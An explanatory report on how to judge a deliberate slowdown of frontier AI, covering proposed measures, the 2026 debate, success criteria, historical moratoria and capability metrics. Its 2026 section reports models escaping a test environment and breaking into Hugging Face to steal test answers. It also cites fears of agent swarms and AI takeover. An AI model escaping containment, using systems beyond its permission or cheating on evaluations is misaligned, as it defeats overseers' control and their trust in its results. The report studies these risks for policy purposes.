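# How to Judge Whether a Deliberate Slowdown of AI Has Succeeded

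## What slowing AI means and how it can be done

Slowing AI means deliberately making artificial intelligence advance or spread into use later than it otherwise would. Until 2026 the idea appeared mostly in open letters and think-tank proposals. That year the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed it and President Trump rejected it, although his administration had already held back new models on security grounds.

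Most of the argument concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, whether released or not. A handful of companies build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Slowing the frontier without stopping it for good has come to be called "pacing". The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines pacing in its proposals *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction. On this definition, a company can keep training models and still be pacing, so long as the next level of capability arrives later than it otherwise would.

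### What drives AI progress

In training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, first until the model predicts text well and then, in post-training, until it carries out tasks well. The quality of the model depends on computing power (compute), algorithms, data, and increasingly on how much of the research AI does itself.

Compute is the easiest of these to see. Models trained with more of it have become more capable in a fairly regular way, which is why companies spend so heavily on chips and data centres. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that the cost of a model of a given quality was falling roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $25 million next year and a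 little over $6 million the year after. Amodei said companies spent more than before to build better models, rather than keeping the savings.

Increases in training compute and improvements in algorithms multiply, and researchers call the product effective compute. If better algorithms made training four times as efficient in a year, a company that doubled its training compute would have eight times the effective compute, and one that bought no new chips would still have four times as much. A freeze on hardware would therefore not stop progress at first. Over a longer period, it would probably slow progress more than this calculation suggests, because researchers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

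Training data includes ordinary text, practice tasks with automatic scoring, and material written by other AI models. Companies can stockpile it, so a company that expects a ban on training can generate data beforehand and use it the day the ban ends.

The work AI does on its own development is the newest driver of progress and the one behind most of the alarm. Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. When each generation of models speeds up work on the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, an AI would build its successor without human involvement. The companies had not reached that point in 2026, but they were far enough along that extrapolating from the pace of earlier years had become risky.

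This report uses two measures of AI capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

### Capability and deployment

A policy can slow improvements in the best AI models without slowing the spread of AI use, or the reverse. The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes AI methods, the applications built on them and the adoption of those applications. It argues that the three move on different timescales, with the largest economic effects taking decades. On that view, a government worried about jobs or misuse by the public could achieve a good deal by slowing deployment alone.

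Slowing deployment would do much less about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to help develop the next one. In the summer of 2026, the US government imposed restrictions that affected several models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These restrictions clearly slowed deployment, but they may not have slowed capability, since a delayed release does not by itself stop research inside the company.

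A slowdown can also make AI capability rise more slowly without delaying public releases. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would do this by barring companies from using a new model for their own research until months after they could sell it to the public.

### The kinds of measure

A pause on training is the simplest measure to describe. The AI Futures Project would enforce one by requiring companies to use their compute only for serving outside customers and to leave the rest idle. This would stop frontier training, though engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run. The group regards a pause as a stopgap until there is an arrangement that allows training to resume. A narrower version would restrict only post-training. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, suggest that inspectors measure how much a model gains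 from post-training. If the gain is too large, they would forbid deploying the model or using that kind of post-training.

Rules that reserve minimum shares of compute for other uses let companies keep earning revenue and keep training, but with less compute for training. The AI Futures Project gives the example of reserving at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. The safety minimum is hard to enforce because much research serves both safety and capability, and a regulator will usually know less about it than the company does. The group would therefore require companies to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capability research would then be paying for work that also benefited its competitors. However, a company may keep its best methods out of safety experiments if publishing the results would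 reveal them, so the group would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement works. A company could also get around the customer minimum by paying an outside firm to generate training data on its models and then buying the data back. To prevent this, the proposal bars companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

A cap on research compute can set the same limit as floors on other uses. Research compute is what a company uses for experiments, training and AI research agents, rather than for serving customers. Floors of 70% and 25% leave at most 5% for capability work, so a company with 100,000 chips could use up to 5,000 of them for it. A government could instead write the 5% cap into law and leave the company to decide how to use the rest.

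Waiting periods delay the use of new AI models in AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use a model for this research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei has proposed a milder initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, with an exemption for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The more AI contributes to research, the more such a rule would slow it. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose the rule.

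A capability threshold restricts models based on what they can do. A regulator might, for instance, bar any model above a set ECI score from AI research. Amodei prefers thresholds to compute caps. He would have an agency block the training or deployment of models that pass a given capability level without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that he gives no figures for those levels, which makes the proposal hard to assess for now. In the long run, the AI Futures Project would limit risk itself, with outside assessors certifying that a company runs, say, less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. This would address what people worry about, but nobody yet knows how to measure that risk well, and every company would have a motive to argue for a lower estimate.

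One way to slow AI is to hold back releases, as the US government did with Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Limits on chips or data centres act earlier in development. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei has asked Washington to keep powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, to act against smugglers and to curb China's remote use of data centres in other countries. Choussat and Khoja describe a limit on data centres in which engineers refit particular sites so that they can run models but cannot carry out the first and largest stage of training.

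Almost all of these measures need someone to check compliance. Sceptics of an agreement with China point out that the technology for monitoring chips without exposing trade secrets is not ready. Choussat and Khoja reply that human inspectors would be enough. AI companies already log experiments and messages, and many record their employees' screens, so inspectors working on site with read-only access to those records could spot a forbidden training run. They would also compare chipmakers' sales with declared data centres, and look for hidden ones using satellite images and data on electricity use. Each country would have to open its laboratories to the other's inspectors. Choussat and Khoja argue that the secrets leak anyway, but that may not reassure a company trying to protect its lead.

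### How slowing became a live policy in 2026

At the start of the year, even sympathetic company heads thought slowing AI was hopeless. In his January essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei called substantially slowing AI fundamentally untenable. In a critical review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi objected that Amodei was ruling out serious action on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

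Events in July changed the mood. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it.

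Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures a few days later. That is many insiders but a small share of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi, 2026) reproduced a tally from the first evening that put signatories at about 4% of staff across three companies: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind.

The signatories' main argument was about competition. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that going slower would provide much-needed time but no single actor would stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

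On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI to be improved more slowly now. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause pointless when an open letter proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Current models are strong enough to study for this purpose, and he thought even an extra year or two of study before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

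Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with governments helping where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, the democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states, especially China. None of these steps would halt AI development. A sequel published at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but it also set out principles for a law and announced some voluntary delays at Anthropic.

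Rivals quickly backed him. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signalled support.

President Trump called the companies' fears a hoax and told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His former AI adviser David Sacks wrote that if a company's unreleased models are frightening, it can slow down without anyone's permission, and that it has selfish reasons to do so, since it would be liable for a damaging cyberattack. He suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. Sacks and Gao disagree about what one company's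 restraint achieves. It may well make that company's own models safer, but if a competitor is close behind, the most advanced models will still arrive at nearly the same date.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI runs on, said the United States "should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", but added that Nvidia would ship nothing unsafe, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He had been less categorical a few weeks earlier, saying that laboratories that felt out of control should pace themselves, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026).

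Chinese commentators interpreted the essay in light of its request for tighter chip controls. An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the same paper that no company would slow down and that each wanted the others to (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). China Daily was also hostile but called for the US and China to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

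On 29 September, six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Huang, signed a voluntary White House accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it commits their companies to internal controls, internal checks on those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. None of these four measures limits how fast the companies may develop AI.

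Much of this quarrel is about motives, which are harder to establish than the effects of a slowdown. The objections suggest what to check when judging those effects. Ma's prediction can be tested by checking whether the pace fell at all. If it did, a judge must ask whether the policy caused the fall, because Sacks has given a reason companies might have slowed anyway. Amodei himself told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what happens if China does not slow down, so a judge must also ask whether the work moved to another country, another company or a less visible part of the same company. Because Huang and others expect American prosperity to depend on AI, it also matters whether the slowdown was orderly or came with a recession or comparable disruption.

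## Deciding in advance what would count as success

Each of those checks needs a standard, and whoever proposes a slowdown should write it down before the slowdown begins. Afterwards, people will be able to choose from several measures of AI progress, which may disagree. A 2026 report on automated AI research from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, gives an example. Anthropic's Mythos models were on a new, higher trend on the company's own benchmarks, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup in its independent tests as of August. If a slowdown had been in force that summer, its supporters could have cited real results from Epoch AI, and its critics could have cited real results from Anthropic.

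The statement has to specify the quantity being measured, such as a time horizon or a capability index, and whose models count. If only released models count, a company can pass by holding back its best model while using it in its own research. If only one company's models count, the policy can look successful while a rival takes the lead. The statement should also specify the size of the change, because the measurements are noisy and a judge looking only for "slower" growth will find it in any quarter of weak results. Setting a date for the judgement stops either side from waiting for a month that suits it. The statement should include a limit on tolerable disruption, since a financial crash would also slow AI and few people would call that a success. It also needs a condition for ending the policy, so that a temporary measure doesn't lapse or continue merely because nobody decided otherwise.

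### Growth rate, delay and time in a dangerous range

A slowdown can lower the growth rate of capability, delay a given capability, or keep the best models within a dangerous range of capability for longer. A policy can achieve one of these effects while having little effect on another, though people often treat them as the same thing.

Suppose the best model's time horizon is 10 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. A year contains 12 / 3.6 = 3.33 doublings, so the horizon grows about tenfold (2^3.33), to 100 hours. If a policy lengthens the doubling time to 7.2 months, the year contains only 1.67 doublings, and the horizon grows about 3.2-fold, to 32 hours.

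The slowdown factor is how many times longer the same advance takes with the policy than without it, which here is 2. The delay is how much later a given capability arrives. With the policy, a 32-hour horizon arrives after twelve months instead of six, a delay of six months. If the policy stays in force, a 100-hour horizon arrives after 24 months instead of twelve, a delay of a year. Because the delay depends on the capability, anyone claiming a delay has to specify which capability they mean.

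If a policy lasts D months at a slowdown factor of k, companies make D/k months' worth of normal progress. The delay when it ends is therefore D × (1 − 1/k). A year at half speed causes a delay of 12 × (1 − 1/2), or six months. A complete halt stops progress, so the delay equals the length of the halt. A six-week halt followed by normal growth therefore delays later progress by at most six weeks, and may well delay it by less, because researchers can still have ideas and companies can still collect chips and data during the halt.

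The growth rate falls by 100% during the six-week halt and by only 50% during the slow year, yet the slow year causes more than four times as much delay. Once normal growth resumes, the halt leaves the time horizon on any given day about 23% shorter than it would have been, and the slow year leaves it about 68% shorter.

To see the effect on time spent in a dangerous range, suppose, purely for illustration, the range runs from a 100-hour to a 1,000-hour horizon.

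| Policy | Best model reaches 100 hours | Best model reaches 1,000 hours | Time in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Six-week halt at the start | Month 13 | Month 25 | 12 months |
| Half speed for the first year | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| Complete halt for the first year | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| Half speed from 100 to 1,000 hours only | Month 12 | Month 36 | 24 months |

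Halting for a year at the start and moving at half speed within the range both delay the 1,000-hour model by twelve months, but only the second gives researchers an extra year with models of the kind they are worried about.

### Rival standards of success

The simplest standard is the fall in the growth rate. It requires no agreement about why AI is dangerous, so people with different worries can accept it. But it ranks a six-week halt above a year at half speed, which seems clearly wrong. Delay, or a slowdown factor over a stated period, is a better measure. Even delay misses one possible benefit, which is practice. The AI Futures Project favours trying moderate pacing immediately, partly so that governments and companies learn how to do it before they need to do it aggressively. Such a trial could succeed even if it caused little delay.

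Amodei wants capability to advance slowly enough for "risk prevention" to keep up. His outside evaluators would confirm that companies had taken adequate time to align and safeguard their models. He expects progress to still seem fast. By this standard, a modest slowdown could succeed, and a large one could fail if companies wasted the time. The standard is hard to apply because evaluators can measure capability as a time horizon in hours but have no similar unit for alignment. A workable version would probably require evaluators to confirm a published list of safeguards and tests before models reach the next level of capability. Completing the list would still not prove that the slowdown helped, since companies might have finished it on time without one.

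Felipe Calero argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that what matters is time spent in a "critical window", the range of capability just short of serious danger, where preparation does the most good. Researchers there can experiment on models close to the ones they fear, and the models can help with the work. Like Amodei, he thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have gained time when it was of little use, and might even have lost some later. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause on training, so when the pause ends companies can train much stronger models for the same money, and capability grows faster than usual for a while. If this rebound cut the doubling time in the example above from 3.6 months to 3 throughout the dangerous range, models would pass through the range in ten months instead of twelve.

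The AI Futures Project's modelling also suggests that most of the time gained by holding research compute to a fixed share comes at relatively low levels of capability, before AI can do much to help with safety.

Nobody knows where the window begins, and people may not recognise it while they are in it. Calero concedes this weakness in the standard, and I see no way around it. Extra time in the window can also do harm, because it gives thieves longer to steal a model and other developers longer to catch up. So a judge would have to fix a range in advance, count the months spent in it and check what researchers did with them. Calero accepts that a full pause could be right if danger arrives abruptly, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparation takes longer than a slowdown would allow.

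The AI Futures Project proposes a monthly limit on risk because it sees pace as only a stand-in for risk. In its worked example, unrestrained AI development takes a year and a half to go from fully automating coding to beating top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation lowers that chance to about 40%, and from this the group derives a limit averaging roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. It acknowledges that this is enormous compared with the limit for aircraft, where US regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

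A monthly limit on risk allows more total risk the longer the transition takes, which is a problem when the aim is also to slow down. Three companies that each run a 1% risk a month reach a combined risk of about 40% after a year and a half. If the same transition takes three years at the same monthly risk, the total is about two-thirds. A judge should therefore ask for the risk over the whole transition as well as the monthly figure. Survival would be weak evidence of success, because on the group's own numbers the world had a one-in-four chance of avoiding a takeover at full speed.

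IFP wants the government and companies to specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. The government would encourage a company to move staff and compute only if it crossed the threshold. Those resources would go into either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. IFP also wants near-term measures to have few downsides if the danger never appears, and not to put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. It says AI research under this plan might still improve capabilities much faster than today. Success would mean that the thresholds were set in time and that resources moved when a company crossed one. IFP leaves the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, so this test can't be applied yet.

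The same policy can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. A year at half speed that ends before models become dangerous would succeed if measured by delay, but fail if measured by time added to the critical window. IFP would probably count it as a mistake if nobody had crossed a threshold. A company that switched to a safer but less efficient design, or withdrew a model it caught misbehaving, might greatly reduce risk without a measurable delay.

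Delay is still the best thing to check first when a policy is presented as a slowdown. Amodei and Calero both want to gain time, and without a delay there is no extra time. But a government that adopts a measure to lower risk or redirect research should say so at the outset, and evaluators should not then call it a failure merely because capability kept growing.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

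Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to work with DNA from SV40, a virus that carries tumour genes. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague worried that the material might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he could not be certain his staff were safe. By the summer of 1973, other researchers had put antibiotic resistance genes into *E. coli*, and the genes still worked there.

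In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. For experiments that would insert other animal DNA, they asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. They also requested an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their evidence was weak, since it concerned "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result of the deferral.

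Their condition for resuming was less clear. Near the start of the letter, Berg and colleagues asked for a halt until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. At the end, they asked for it to last until there had been "attempts" to evaluate the hazards, which are much easier to complete than an evaluation, and "some resolution" of the outstanding questions.

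Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, although many protested. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, with some dissent, that the research should go on under strict rules. Berg (2004) recalled in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that they had little data to base that judgement on. So they had not really evaluated the hazards, but they could meet the other half of the condition by containing them.

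According to the National Library of Medicine, the NIH guidelines of July 1976 for recombinant DNA research assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers on exit. For biological containment, EK1 required a standard strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the gut. EK2 required a weakened strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm the safety of such bacteria by feeding them to animals. The guidelines included a procedure for changing the rules as experience accumulated, and within a few years that experience indicated that the dangers were minimal.

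Whether the moratorium succeeded depends on the standard. The signatories got the deferral, committee, meeting and guidelines they had asked for. The delay was short, about seven months to Asilomar and two years to the guidelines, and the National Library of Medicine says progress slowed only briefly. The moratorium can have reduced risk very little, because the risk turned out to be very small. Berg later emphasised that scientists had won the public's trust and that Congress had passed no restrictive law. These are real achievements, but neither was an aim of the 1974 letter. Berg had been less sure of the outcome in a March 1977 television interview, quoted in Distillations, where he called the decision right for its time and place but did not know what he would say if he had to make it again.

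### The gain-of-function funding pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The controversial kind makes viruses deadlier or more contagious so that scientists can learn what a future pandemic might look like. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a first pause, which began in January 2012 after two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Thirty-nine researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

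The US government imposed its own pause on 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It withheld new funding from projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy on such research, which it hoped to do in less than a year. An agency head could exempt work urgently necessary for public health or national security.

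This pause was narrower than the word suggests. In an FAQ that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said it had stopped existing contract work but had only asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. It also encouraged privately funded researchers to pause. Computer modelling, experiments on isolated genes and routine flu surveillance could continue. NIH wrote to the leaders of 18 projects that might be affected. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014) reported that within two months NIH had exempted seven studies, five using mice to study MERS and two on flu. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, the government had by the end paused 21 projects and then funded 10 of them through exemptions.

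The review took far longer than planned. Epstein lists two international symposia, a risk-benefit analysis by a contractor, and recommendations from a federal advisory board in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, but each department had to write its own rules before it could resume funding. The health department issued its rules that December, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause there after 38 months. No other department issued such rules, so the pause formally remained in force for the rest of the government.

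The condition for ending the pause was easy to verify, because anyone can see whether a government has adopted a policy, but it did not require the policy to make research safer. Tom Inglesby, a health-security expert at Johns Hopkins, told CIDRAP (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*) that he would have liked to see the new framework working before the pause ended. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, doubted from the start that the review could settle the decision. He told NPR, in a report carried by KRCU Public Radio (2014), that it would still be somebody's judgement call, whatever numbers the review produced.

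People were just as divided over what it had achieved. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, saw no particularly significant change, because his agency had kept funding some of these experiments and the new rules only made the process regular. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told Scientific American that a formal review was "a small step forward" but that a proper one should reject such experiments. He also wanted the moratorium extended to privately funded research. The moratorium did delay some work. The virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka told CIDRAP that his team had been studying flu mutations without live virus and would now propose testing them in viruses.

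Later evidence makes the new policy look even weaker. According to Epstein, the health department reviewed only four projects under the policy in the seven years after the pause. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the policy missed most of the work. The dispute over coronavirus research in Wuhan, which NIH had funded during the pause, arose from a similar ambiguity. NIH had ruled that the grant fell outside the restrictions, though it required the researchers to stop and report if an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Critics thought this was the kind of work the pause should have covered.

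In May 2025 President Trump again stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, pending another new policy (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025). The policy was due within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In July 2025 NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments. Even critics of gain-of-function work objected, Reason (2025) reported, because some of the projects involved bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. The policy appeared on 28 July 2026, almost fifteen months after the order. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as a ban on federal support for the dangerous work. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping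 High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) justifies the ban on the grounds that the benefits of some research do not outweigh the risks, so nobody should do it anywhere.

### A test for an AI slowdown

A government that wanted to slow frontier AI development in the US to half speed for a year could avoid the worst of these problems by publishing a short statement beforehand. The statement would commit it to tracking the longest time horizon of any model at the leading companies, including internal models, as measured by outside evaluators. It would also forecast how much that horizon would grow in the year without the policy, say tenfold. Perfect compliance would give a delay of six months, but measurement is imperfect, so the government might set the pass mark at four. The policy would then pass if the horizon grew to no more than about 4.6 times its starting length. The judgement would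 come six months after the year ended, when evaluators had tested the last of the models. A recession or comparable disruption caused by the policy would count as failure even if the delay was long enough.

The policy would end when the evaluators confirmed that the safeguards on a published list were in place, or after twelve months unless the government gave public reasons for renewing it. Without the list, the government could end the slowdown by adopting a document, as it did in 2017. A delay in agreeing the safeguards could also keep a one-year measure in place for three years if there were no time limit. Companies might still get exemptions, but the exempted models would count towards the measured horizon.

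## Measuring how fast AI capability is advancing

To pass in that example, growth had to be at most 4.6-fold against a forecast of tenfold, so evaluators need a measure that can distinguish the two. The three serious candidates are the time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and log-perplexity, which is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of unseen text. They draw on such different data that a slowdown could show up clearly in one but not in another.

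### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. To calculate one, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them as they finish each task as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

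A model then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task in human time and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On a task of length h, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half, whatever the value of β. That length is the 50% time horizon.

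A ten-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The human times also come from people new to the project, and someone who knows the code well might need much less time. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on each task varies. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

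From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, put the doubling time on tasks that a computer can mark at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

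Estimates of individual models' time horizons are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's error range for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is a larger factor than a year's growth at the current rate.

The shape of the curve explains much of this. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the best public models of that time a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, which implies a β of about two-thirds. With that slope, doubling a model's horizon from 12 to 24 hours raises its success rate on 12-hour tasks only from 50% to about 61%. Results on a few long tasks can therefore determine whether the horizon seems to have doubled, and METR had few such tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that its set of 228 tasks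 included 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work.

Judging a slowdown depends more on how fast the time horizon grows than on its length, and the growth rate is easier to measure accurately. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would be unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for failed human attempts and errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although an error as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

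The choice of tasks matters more. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected or removed some old ones, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though AI had not sped up between the two calculations. An evaluator who changed tests during a slowdown could therefore create or hide a change of about a fifth in the measured doubling time. Once there are enough new models to fit a trend, the effect of a policy that halved the speed of progress should stand out from errors of this size, but the effect of a 10% slowdown would not.

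Another problem is that multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same advance in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. METR estimates time horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025. A forecast that relies heavily on those years would probably be too steep, and ordinary progress would then look like a successful slowdown.

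Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of its own peers, so the graph is almost useless for judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers or endanger anyone. METR largely concedes that the tasks are contrived. They need no cooperation with others, seldom penalise mistakes and seldom require the model to economise on a scarce resource. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks.

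For judging a slowdown, the biased sample of testers is the lesser worry, because unusually fast testers would shorten all the time horizons by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. But ErnestScribbler thinks the doubling time could change if METR used stronger testers on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check.

The unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and concluded that horizons there also grew exponentially, though from very different levels. That supports using the trend. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam collected figures on real tasks inside AI companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes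 at OpenAI, while estimates derived from METR's tests would suggest tasks 33 to 41 times longer. A constant gap would not change the measured growth rate, but Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

The measured pace of progress depends on the success rate used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, so these figures can't replace a fixed test. They are still worth collecting during a slowdown, because it would be a bad sign if progress slowed on METR's tasks but not in the company's own research.

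### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI covers a wider range of abilities than METR's tasks do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

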